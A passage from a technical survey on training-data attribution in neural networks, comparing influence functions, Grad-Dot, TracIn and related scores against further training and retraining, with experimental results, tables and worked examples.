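However, the bound alone does not show that any of this happens. $A$ depends on the size of the curvature, not its sign, so the bound grows exponentially even on a convex quadratic loss where every nudge dies away. Schioppa and colleagues call the bound "quite pessimistic" and use experiments to measure how fast real runs separate.

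### BERT and ResNet

The experiments used BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 (film-review sentences labeled positive or negative), and a ResNet (a convolutional image classifier), trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The original and reweighted runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers, so they differed only in the reweighting.

Starting from an intermediate checkpoint, they compared training with and without extra weight on 16 training examples at every step. The distance between the two runs grew quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose almost linearly with the summed learning rate, with fitted slopes between 30 and 130. For BERT, the linear fit explained at least 90% of the variance.

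The slopes depended on $\varepsilon$, which is a more direct sign of trouble than the exponential growth. If the distance were proportional to $\varepsilon$, changing $\varepsilon$ would shift the logarithmic curve up or down without changing its slope. The distance does not grow very fast in the slower phase, though. At BERT's training learning rate of 0.00001, it doubles about every 530 steps with a slope of 130, and about every 2,300 steps with a slope of 30.

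The second experiment tested the scores themselves. Schioppa and colleagues picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and computed the scores at one checkpoint. For each training example, they continued training with 1/100 of its loss subtracted at every step, and compared the test losses with those of an unmodified run. At each step, they correlated the 512 differences in test loss with the 512 old scores. They repeated this nine times with different examples.

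For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. A later checkpoint gave the same pattern, and averaging the scores over three checkpoints did not help. The ResNet's correlation was never as high. With gradient products, it peaked at about 0.3 and took longer to fall to zero. BERT's correlation also fell more slowly when Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned the model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares.

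A poor numerical method can also produce a low correlation that looks like fading. When they computed the influence functions with conjugate gradients, a standard way of applying an inverse Hessian, the correlation stayed near zero from the start. Conjugate gradients assumes positive curvature, but the lowest curvature they found in the ResNet was about −5. At the ResNet's initial learning rate of 0.1, each step would multiply a small parameter change in that direction by 1.5. They recommend the conjugate residual method, which does not require positive curvature.

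The intervention was also much stronger than removing an example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so deleting one lowers its weight in the average loss from 1/50,000 to zero. If the batch loss is an average, subtracting 1/100 of an image's loss at every step is about 500 times as strong, and it trains the model to do worse on that image. The effect of a true deletion might stay predictable for longer, but in the example with 10% growth per step, making the perturbation 500 times smaller would add only about 65 steps.

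### Correcting errors in 50 steps

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores are still useful over short stretches of training. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the correct answer and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. They also fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, without relabelling them. As a baseline, they relabelled random examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

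On the film reviews, both methods clearly beat the baseline. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps. Fine-tuning on opposing examples was ineffective there, because only 54% of them had the desired label.

This result is useful, but it doesn't precisely test how long scores last. Training on any relabelled examples similar to the test case should move its prediction in the right direction, even if the scores are poor estimates of individual effects. The correction steps were also large, with a learning rate of 0.001. For BERT, 50 such steps have the same summed learning rate as 5,000 steps of its ordinary training, so they are not a short stretch of training in terms of the exponential bound.

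### Other reasons for old scores to fail

The fading experiment does not show that the first-order expansion was at fault, because a score from the starting checkpoint also lacks the later gradients and curvatures. In the quadratic example, effects are exactly proportional to the size of the nudge however long training lasts, so the first-order expansion is exact, but Grad-Dot still ranks the two images wrongly after five steps.

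Ilyas and Engstrom give the strongest evidence that a first-order prediction can stay accurate over a whole training run. They computed the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight, including how changing that weight affects every later step. Besides the image classifier already described, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, without a random 1% of the fine-tuning data. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97. The predictions became somewhat less accurate when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected for a first-order estimate.

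Ilyas and Engstrom's method needs training to be smooth. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) defines training as smooth when small changes in the example weights produce only controlled changes in the output and its derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training often becomes smooth after a few hundred initial steps, which are left out of the attribution. This suggests that much of the instability occurs at the beginning. Their derivative is also available only after training has finished, so a developer at epoch 10 cannot compute it for later epochs.

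In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), scores that follow the recorded path were less accurate. The study left an example out of a single step, continued training as before and measured the change in final loss. It compared these changes with scores that include the products of curvature terms and the behaviour of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The table gives the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates for each model.

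| Model and data | Highest learning rate | Lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.21 (at 0.001) | 0.79 (at 0.00001) |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.09 (at 0.001) | 0.79 (at 0.00001) |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.73 (at 0.0001) | 0.84 (at 0.00001) |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.28 (at 0.000006) | 0.67 (at 0.0000005) |

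In the two MNIST networks, accuracy also improved as fewer steps remained after the omission. Very close to the end of training, the ranking of examples within a batch was nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested. Schioppa and colleagues would predict this pattern, and the table shows the same dependence on learning rate in a language model of about a billion parameters. A lower learning rate improves accuracy, but the model also learns less in the same number of steps.

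Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order expansion. Some may also come from how the efficient formula they start from approximates curvature. It replaces each Hessian with an average of outer products of gradients, which never has negative curvature, so the resulting scores cannot represent the directions in which nudges grow. Ilyas and Engstrom use exact derivatives, which can represent those directions. This may help explain their higher correlations, along with their smoother training and the larger share of data they remove.

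### How far real runs separate

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made a single small change to a network's parameters and then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical batches. They compared the resulting solutions using the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between two sets of parameters. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the very start of training led the copies to clearly different solutions. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes produced a barrier.

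The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training. This does not necessarily contradict Schioppa and colleagues, because their reweighting pushed the model at every step, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed it once. For attribution, it matters more that changes of very different sizes led to almost the same distance. If the parameters had responded in proportion, a change ten times larger would have produced ten times the distance. The first-order expansion therefore failed even though the runs did not separate exponentially.

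Kwok and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a pretrained model is usually far more stable than training from scratch. But more pretraining did not always improve stability. On two of the five language tasks they tested with BERT models, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers.

Stability can differ greatly between checkpoints of the same model. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. They changed its weights by a relative size of about 0.00001 at different points, then replayed the same batches with and without the change. When they changed the weights at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token in about 27% of cases 1,000 steps later. When they made the change at step 4,000, the versions disagreed in only 1% to 1.5% of cases. Average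 loss differed by at most 0.06 in both cases, so a developer watching the loss curve would probably not have noticed the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast in two more runs with other random seeds, though the sensitive checkpoints came at different times. Small changes to the optimizer's running averages had about as much effect as small changes to the weights. How long a score lasts therefore depends on more than the weights, though most scores use only the weights. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average disagreement was only 2.3% after 200 steps and after 1,000 steps.

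These perturbations were mostly random noise, and neither study computed attribution scores. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed training text instead. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, using eight random seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real person, about an invented person, or made of random characters. One model per seed received no replacement.

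Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than those that had seen the other passage. Their loss was lower by 0.039 on the passage about the invented person and by 0.044 on the one about the real person, and each difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable. For the invented person, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.025, so the effect must have shrunk. For the real person, it could reliably detect only effects of 0.079 or more, so it would probably have missed the original effect of 0.044 even if it had lasted.

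Meanwhile, the parameter distance from the unmodified run rose from 1.4 after 50 steps to 8.7 after 100, and ended at 237, or 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. The content of the one replacement passage made almost no difference to this distance. Random characters moved the model about as far as fluent prose. At the end, the largest gap in loss on a passage was between the unmodified models and other models that also hadn't trained on that passage.

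That last result shows that a single pair of runs can be misleading. The measured effect of removing an example combines what the model learned from it with the divergence between runs that almost any change would cause. As training continues, the divergence can become the larger part, and a score based on the example's content then predicts little of the measured effect. Averaging over seeds can recover a systematic effect if there is one.

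### Longer training in practice

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether influence scores could help change how often language models declined to answer unanswerable questions, using full fine-tuning runs of four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the 2.5% of examples with the most helpful or most harmful scores, or doubling their weight, had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts also produced no consistent pattern.

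Replacing the answers in the same examples had larger and more lasting effects than replacing answers in random ones, so the scores had identified useful examples even though they did not predict the effect of reweighting them. The effect of replacing answers was often large early and then declined for examples with helpful scores, but it could build gradually for examples with harmful scores. The scores estimate changes in the probability of particular answers, while the experiment counted refusals, so fading is only one possible reason for the failed predictions.

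Deng and colleagues tested which horizon works best for choosing training data, using the small fully connected network on MNIST. They scored each candidate by its estimated effect 2, 5, 10 or 25 steps later. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error, so a lower learning rate favours a longer horizon. For Llama 3.2-1B, choosing data during training with a two-step horizon did at least as well as choosing it in advance with scores from a complete earlier run. Some of that advantage may come from scoring the data on the current model, since the earlier scores described a model that had trained on different data.

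## Further training as a yardstick for comparing methods

Schioppa and colleagues tested only two kinds of score and used a single pair of runs for each example they reweighted. Wei and colleagues developed the same idea into a standard for judging any attribution method that needs only a finished model, and used it to compare eight methods. They posted the work in December 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

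To score a training image for the misread seven, the developer starts from the saved parameters θ and trains further twice, once on the full training set $D$ and once on $D_{-i}$, which lacks image $i$. Let $\Delta(D,s)$ and $\Delta(D_{-i},s)$ be the resulting changes in the parameters, where the random seed $s$ sets the order of the images. The score is the average difference in test loss over many seeds:

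$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[L\big(z_{test};\,\theta+\Delta(D_{-i},s)\big) - L\big(z_{test};\,\theta+\Delta(D,s)\big)\Big]$$

The run on the full data is necessary because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so more training changes the test loss whether or not an image is removed. Suppose the loss on the misread seven is 1.61 now, 1.20 after five more epochs on all the images, and 1.22 after five more epochs without one of them. The missing image helps a little, since the loss is 0.02 higher without it than with it. Without the full-data run, 1.22 could only be compared with 1.61, which would make the image look harmful.

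Wei and colleagues simulated deleting an example by subtracting $1/n$ of its loss from the loss of every batch, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Over an epoch, this roughly cancels the example's own contribution. The subtracted fraction is much smaller than the 1/100 that Schioppa and colleagues used.

### Two ways to subtract the effect of longer training

The formula above subtracts the loss after full-data training from every score. On two of the six datasets that Wei and colleagues used, this caused the common shift mentioned earlier, which varied from epoch to epoch. Because every score uses the same full-data runs, any difference between those runs and all the runs with a missing example, even one due to chance, can move every score together. Adding a constant to every score changes the cosine similarity, so a varying shift makes the curve jump even if the pattern of effects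 stays the same.

For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean over the runs with missing examples. With $r$ seeds and $l$ left-out examples, the score becomes

$$a_i = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{s=1}^{r}\Big[L\big(z_{test};\theta+\Delta(D_{-i},s)\big) - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{k=1}^{l}L\big(z_{test};\theta+\Delta(D_{-k},s)\big)\Big]$$

Any common shift cancels, and the full-data run is no longer needed. However, a score now measures how helpful an example is relative to the others tested. If all 50 examples help the misread seven, the least helpful ones still get negative scores. The mean of the predictions is not subtracted, so a method that correctly predicts a benefit from every example loses some cosine similarity.

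### From a Taylor expansion to the familiar scores

Further training takes far too much compute for everyday use. Wei and colleagues needed 5,000 runs that each fine-tuned BERT for one more epoch. Each run took about 12 minutes, for a total of about 1,000 GPU-hours. But if further training changes the parameters only slightly, a Taylor expansion of the loss predicts the result, and the familiar gradient-based scores can be derived from that expansion.

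Let $G$ be the gradient of the average training loss at the saved parameters and $H$ its Hessian. Further training then roughly minimises

$$G\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

The last term penalises moving far from the saved parameters, and λ is the damping. Leaving out example $i$ changes the gradient from $G$ to $G - g_i/n$.

A first-order expansion drops the term with $H$. The best change is then $-G/\lambda$ with all the data and $-(G-g_i/n)/\lambda$ without the example. In the difference between them, $G$ cancels and $g_i/(n\lambda)$ remains. Taking the inner product with the test gradient gives the predicted change in test loss:

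$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\; g_{test}\cdot g_i$$

This is Grad-Dot multiplied by a constant, so the damping has no effect on the ranking.

With the curvature included, and treating the removal as a small change in weight, the difference between the two parameter changes is

$$\Delta(D_{-i})-\Delta(D) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(g_i + H_i\,\Delta(D)\big)$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the example's own loss. Without the term $H_i\Delta(D)$, this leads to the usual damped influence function. At a minimum the term is zero, because more training on the same data changes nothing. Koh and Liang neglected it on the grounds that it is small near a minimum. Wei and colleagues also leave it out of their experiments, to match existing methods.

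Adding the missing term $H_i\Delta(D)$ to $g_i$ gives approximately the example's gradient after the further training. The usual influence function uses the old gradient $g_i$ instead, so it leaves out one of the two causes of drift, the change in the training gradient's direction.

The one-parameter regression shows how much this can matter. Suppose the training set has 1,000 copies each of A and B, so removing one copy is a small change, and training starts from θ = 1.5 with no damping. The gradient there is 0.5 for a copy of A and −1.5 for a copy of B, so the usual formula predicts that removing a B will shift the final parameter three times as far as removing an A. But after training to the minimum, the two removals give shifts of about 0.0005 in opposite directions, because the two gradients have equal size at the minimum, θ = 2. Adding the missing term to the formula gives the correct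 shift for both.

But the predicted effect on the test loss is still wrong, because the formula uses the test gradient at θ = 1.5, which is −0.5, while the gradient at θ = 2 is zero. For each removal, it predicts a change in test loss of magnitude 0.00025, about 2,000 times the real change. A score that corrected both gradients would avoid this error, but computing it would require predicting where further training will take the model.

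### Damping and the length of training

If the Hessian has negative curvature in some direction, the damping λ must exceed the magnitude of that curvature for the quadratic above to have a minimum. Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of −5 in a ResNet, which would require a damping above 5.

Damping also changes which examples score highest. When λ is much larger than every curvature, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the influence function gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 10 and a test gradient of (2, −1), the images with gradients (1, −3) and (2, 0) have damped scores of

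$$\frac{2}{1+\lambda}+\frac{3}{10+\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{1+\lambda}$$

With no damping, the scores are 2.3 and 4. They are equal at λ = 17. For larger λ, the image with gradient (1, −3) ranks first, as it does under Grad-Dot.

A penalty on distance has much the same effect as stopping early. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) therefore interpret a damped influence function as predicting the effect of a limited number of gradient descent steps. For plain gradient descent, $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ correspond roughly to a damping of $1/(\eta T)$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the switch at λ = 17 corresponds to about six steps. If the developer leaves the images out of every step, the measured order switches between the tenth and eleventh steps, so the conversion gives only the right order of magnitude.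 Still, the choice of damping value partly determines how much further training the score describes.

### Shortcuts for the curvature

Large networks have far too many parameters for anyone to invert their Hessian directly. Most influence methods begin with the Gauss-Newton approximation. If the loss ℓ depends on the parameters through a single output $f$, the Hessian of an example's loss has two parts:

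$$\ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top} + \ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only $\ell''\nabla f\nabla f^{\top}$, which requires no second derivatives of the network. For the usual losses it never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The table lists how each of the eight methods in Wei and colleagues' experiments treats curvature.

| Method | Treatment of curvature |
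|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | None |
| Grad-Cos | None, but divides Grad-Dot by the lengths of both gradients |
| CG | Finds the inverse times a gradient with conjugate gradients, on the Gauss-Newton matrix |
| LiSSA | Approximates the inverse with a truncated series, on the Gauss-Newton matrix |
| LiSSA-H | The same series with the true Hessian |
| EK-FAC | Treats each layer separately and factorises its Gauss-Newton matrix into smaller ones |
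| TRAK, one model | Compresses the gradients by random projection, then inverts without damping |
| DataInf | Averages the inverses of single-example matrices, layer by layer |

DataInf is the odd one out. An influence function inverts an average over the training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_jg_j^{\top}+\lambda I$. DataInf inverts each $g_jg_j^{\top}+\lambda I$ separately and averages the results. Each of those inverses has a simple formula, so for a single layer the score becomes

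$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g_{test}\cdot g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{(g_{test}\cdot g_j)(g_j\cdot g_i)}{\lambda+\|g_j\|^2}\right]$$

DataInf is Grad-Dot minus a correction. Wei and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two was typically above 0.95, and inferred that the correction is small.

The algebra suggests that this happens because DataInf's correction shrinks each direction by some fraction, and within a layer those fractions add up to less than 1. If the curvature is 100 times the damping along ten directions, a true inverse would shrink the Grad-Dot weight of all ten by about 99%. DataInf can shrink them by no more than 10% each on average, so it keeps about 90% of a component that the other training examples should almost cancel.

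### An objective under which the current model is already optimal

Bae and colleagues dealt with unfinished training differently. Instead of measuring the effect of longer training and subtracting it, they changed the training objective so that there is no such effect. Their proximal Bregman response function gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta'),\,f(x_j;\theta)\big) - \varepsilon L(z_i;\theta') + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

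Here θ are the saved parameters, θ′ are the new ones, and ε is the weight taken away from example $i$, which is $1/n$ for a full removal. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_j$ is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions. In effect, the model trains on the predictions it made at θ instead of the labels. With ε = 0, the parameters stay at θ.

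Under this objective, removing one copy of A from the regression with 2,000 points shifts the parameter by 0.00025 from 1.5. The usual influence function predicts the same shift, which is half of what ordinary further training produces. The missing gradient term does not matter here because the model stays at its current errors.

Influence functions should therefore match this standard well, and they do. Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples, one at a time, from each of several datasets. The table shows the Spearman correlations of influence scores computed with the true Hessian with four measured effects on test loss.

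| Data | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | Difference between two further runs | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Energy | −0.24 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Each dataset has only 20 removals, so a single correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, but the averages rise steadily from left to right.

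Bae and colleagues compared two further runs, much as Wei and colleagues did, but they added the difference between the runs' parameters to the saved parameters and measured the test loss there. This keeps the measurement where the old test gradient still applies, which probably explains part of the improvement over plain further training.

They also split the gap between retraining and influence scores into five steps and measured the average change in outputs at each. For a small transformer language model, the change was 57.9 for starting from the trained model instead of from scratch, 30.8 for adding the distance penalty, 61.7 for replacing the objective, 5.0 for approximating the response by a straight line, and 3.3 for solving the equations approximately. Most of the disagreement with retraining thus comes from the first three steps, which change the quantity being calculated, and relatively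 little comes from the approximations in the last two.

The proximal Bregman response isolates approximation error, so it is good for testing whether LiSSA has been run with sensible settings. But nobody trains a model on the proximal Bregman objective, and a high correlation with the response is no evidence that an old score predicts the results of ordinary training. Wei and colleagues similarly object that the objective was chosen to be close to influence functions. Further training is a harder test, and a more relevant one for a developer who plans to continue training the model.

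### Results on six datasets

Wei and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers for four tabular datasets, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and BERT for the SST-2 film reviews. They averaged over 100 seeds and usually used 100 test examples.

| Data | Task | Examples left out | Longest further training | Equivalent at the original learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Strength | Predict a number | 100 | 500 epochs | 50 epochs |
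| Energy Efficiency | Predict a number | 100 | 500 epochs | 50 epochs |
| FICO | Classify credit records | 100 | 200 epochs | 20 epochs |
| Folktables | Predict income above $50,000 | 100 | 25 epochs | 0.25 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | 50 | 10 epochs | 1 epoch |
| SST-2 | Classify film reviews | 50 | 1 epoch | 0.1 epochs |

The last column matters because they lowered the learning rate for further training, usually to a tenth of the original. They say they used a tenth for every dataset, but the rates they list for Folktables differ by a factor of 100. If the original rates were constant, further training in the BERT experiment moves the model only as far as a tenth of an epoch of the original fine-tuning would.

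Agreement with further training varied widely between datasets. Judging by the scales of the published graphs, the best cosine similarities were above 0.9 on FICO and Folktables, around 0.8 or a little higher on the two regression datasets, between 0.5 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10, and about 0.4 on the film reviews.

Grad-Dot started among the best methods and got worse with further training, as expected from a first-order Taylor approximation, which is most accurate for small changes. How fast it declined depended on the dataset. Wei and colleagues suggest that models further from a minimum decline faster because their parameters have further to move. Grad-Cos followed the same pattern but generally performed worse than Grad-Dot. DataInf also behaved like Grad-Dot and usually performed slightly better.

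CG and LiSSA did not decline, and sometimes improved, but they never reached the early peak of the first-order scores. On Folktables, CG eventually overtook the first-order scores as those fell. LiSSA did less well on the larger models, and LiSSA-H was consistently worse than LiSSA. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, and mostly worse on the other three datasets. TRAK did poorly throughout, but it normally averages over many separately trained models, and here it had only one. Replacing cosine similarity with Spearman correlation grouped the methods in the same way.

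The low, flat curves for CG and LiSSA may partly reflect a damping value suited to a longer stretch of training than the one tested. Wei and colleagues found that both methods agreed better with further training as the damping increased, but they settled on 0.01 and did not tune it further. A heavily damped influence function ranks examples as Grad-Dot does, so one with more damping could probably have matched Grad-Dot's early peak, though with some loss of accuracy later. Wei and colleagues suggest that intermediate damping might combine the strengths of the two kinds of score.

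The distribution of the measured effects is a more immediate cause of the low agreement on images and text. On FICO and Folktables, the effects were spread fairly evenly between helpful and harmful, with tails on both sides. CIFAR-10 had a heavy helpful tail and almost no harmful one, and Grad-Cos matched this shape better than Grad-Dot. The film reviews had only one or two sizeable effects, so the cosine depends largely on whether a method gets those right.

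Changing the optimizer also changed some of the curves. When Wei and colleagues used Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent for the further training of the tabular models, the first-order scores on Folktables peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start. On both regression datasets, CG and LiSSA peaked and then declined. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, which neither Grad-Dot nor the influence function takes into account. The persistence of influence functions can therefore depend on the optimizer.

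### What averaging over seeds adds

Agreement rose with the number of seeds in every experiment, most visibly for the first-order scores, for DataInf and on the film reviews. Part of this rise is due to noise reduction, because noise in the measured effects limits how well even a perfect prediction can correlate with them.

In the earlier fading experiment, Schioppa and colleagues measured each effect with one batch order, so some of the lost accuracy may come from effects specific to that order, which no score from the starting checkpoint could predict. Averaging over orders removes much of that problem, but the first-order scores still lose accuracy as training continues.

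Noise could also grow with further training as runs with different batch orders diverge, which would make 100 seeds less adequate later on and lower every method's curve. But on the tabular data with stochastic gradient descent, CG and LiSSA held steady or rose over the same period, which suggests that growing noise is not the main reason Grad-Dot declined.

### Checks against other standards

To check whether further training is useful in practice, Wei and colleagues used it to find mislabelled data. They flipped the labels of 20% of the tested examples and measured effects after one epoch of further training. They scored detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspect than a correctly labelled one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.758 on FICO, 0.627 on Folktables and 0.995 on the film reviews.

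The figure for the film reviews is striking because the low-compute scores agree least with further training on that dataset. Only one or two effects are sizeable when the labels are correct, but flipped labels evidently create effects large enough to be detected almost perfectly. The Folktables figure is only modestly better than guessing, although the low-compute scores track further training closely on that dataset. A score can therefore approximate further training very well and still be of limited use for a particular task.

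The proximal Bregman response passed a similar test. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits, then used the method to rank each image by its effect on its own loss. The top 20% of images contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones.

Retraining from scratch gave very different results. On the two regression datasets, Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between any gradient-based score and the effect of retraining without an example. Bae and colleagues' results for the same datasets, in the table above, are also weak and inconsistent. The scores estimate how sensitive the finished model is to an example, whereas retraining measures how much the example contributed to the model.

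Other researchers doubt that methods should be ranked by such targets. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues that closer agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not guarantee better retrieval of the relevant documents, because randomness in training affects the target. Its benchmark uses invented facts, so a model can learn each fact only from the documents that state it. This makes the relevant documents known, but retraining without one of them may have no effect if another document repeats the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining, and points out that the examples with the most past influence may not be the best ones to train on next.

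### How much further training to use

Wei and colleagues leave open how long the further training should be. If it is too short, the effect of one example may be too small to measure, especially if the model has already learned that example almost perfectly. The result describes the further-trained model, so if training runs too long, it is little evidence about the model the developer started with.

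Earlier tests of influence functions continued training for too long. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi) also used further training as its ground truth, but did not average over seeds or subtract the effect of training longer. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated its experiment on a dataset of 150 iris flowers. They trained small networks for 60,000 epochs. Then, for each of 40 flowers, they removed that flower from the data and trained only the top layer for another 7,500 epochs. The original paper had reported that influence functions were significantly less accurate in wider and deeper networks, but Epifano and colleagues did not find this.

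When a network trained on handwritten digits was trained further, its test loss jumped sharply. Epifano and colleagues interpret the jumps as the model leaving its minimum, and conclude that the validation procedure may be causing the apparent fragility. Averaging over seeds would smooth such jumps, but it would not bring the runs back close to the original model.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the point where Taylor expansions stop working could help set the limit on further training. This is a reasonable way to define "local", but it is risky for comparing methods because the methods being tested are Taylor expansions. Stopping while Grad-Dot still works well guarantees that it does well on the test. In the two-image example, the test favours Grad-Dot at ten steps but the influence function at eleven.

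A developer can base the test on the training they plan to do. If they will train for another 2,000 steps, they should test the scores at 2,000 steps, with the optimizer and learning rate they intend to use. An auditor, who has no planned training to refer to, could look for the shortest further training at which two separate groups of seeds give similar effects, and then check whether the ranking is much the same at twice that length.

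## Scores that add up effects along the training path

Further training measures sensitivity, so an image that taught the digit classifier a lot in the first epoch gets almost no credit if its gradient is now near zero. Path scores add up effects over the whole run, so they can credit such an image.

TracIn adds up an example's immediate effects on the test loss, while data value embedding, SOURCE and MAGIC add up what remains of each effect when training ends.

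### Adding up immediate effects

Garima and colleagues begin with an idealised run that trains on one example per step. Every change in the test loss then belongs to a single example, whose score is the total fall in loss over the steps that used it:

$$a_i = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z_i}\big[L(z_{test};\theta_t)-L(z_{test};\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

The scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in test loss over the run. If the digit classifier started with no preference between ones and sevens, its loss on the misread seven rose from 0.69 to 1.61, so the training examples' scores for that image add up to −0.92.

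Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect exactly among its examples. TracIn therefore uses the first-order approximation, which is the learning rate times Grad-Dot, divided by the batch size. Computing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses only saved checkpoints:

$$a_i = \sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla L(z_{test};\theta_c)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta_c)$$

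This formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate.

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the step-by-step sum almost certainly gives two identical images different scores, because the model sees them at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them the same score. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in a sense, because another run would visit the images in another order. However, it removes information that is relevant to someone studying one particular run.

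Scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. In a small digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than scores from the last checkpoint. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They advise against the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, and say that checkpoints after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny.

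The weight given to each checkpoint may matter less. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the learning rate fell by a factor of 1,000 during the run, so the formula gives the last checkpoints almost no weight. But weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results in the search for mislabelled images.

### When early help and later harm cancel

Suppose one image scores +5 early in training and −5 late. Its total is 0, the same as for an image that never had any effect.

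A score of 0 may be correct for the image's overall effect, but it doesn't show when the effects occurred. A developer who knew the timing could show the model the image early and then drop it. Lee and colleagues found a real case in their family-tree network, where the dog first helped the network learn about the sparrow and later hindered it.

Whether the total is even right depends on what it is supposed to measure. In the one-parameter regression, training point A has the value 1, B has the value 3 and the test point has the value 2. Training moves θ from 0 to 2. With very small steps, the TracIn scores are:

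| Training up to | Score of A | Score of B | Fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| θ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Steps on A lower the test loss by 0.25 until θ reaches 1, then raise it by the same amount. A's total score of 0 correctly describes how the loss fell, but it is wrong as a prediction of what happens without A, since retraining without A does as much harm as retraining without B. A's downward pull keeps θ from overshooting the test value. TracIn's score doesn't include this benefit because the overshoot never happens in the full run.

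In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) mainly object that TracIn's sum departs from the leave-one-out effect. Garima and colleagues' objection about near copies is the natural reply. Both objections are valid because the methods answer different questions. TracIn divides up a change that occurred during training, while leave-one-out scores describe a hypothetical run without the example.

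An analyst can recover the timing by keeping separate scores for separate periods, as Xu and Wu do. In their one-epoch removal tests, about 10% of the MNIST examples influenced the small neural network early in training but less later, and about 21% gained influence as training went on. Influence fluctuated strongly for another 2.5% and was stable for the rest. These groups are based on influence relative to other examples in the same epoch, because the absolute effects generally shrink during training.

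### Removing an example from a single step

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask what would happen to the final model if one example were missing from a single step $s$, with every other batch unchanged. Their first-order estimate is

$$a_i^{(s)} = \eta_s\,\nabla L(z_{test};\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla L(z_i;\theta_s)$$

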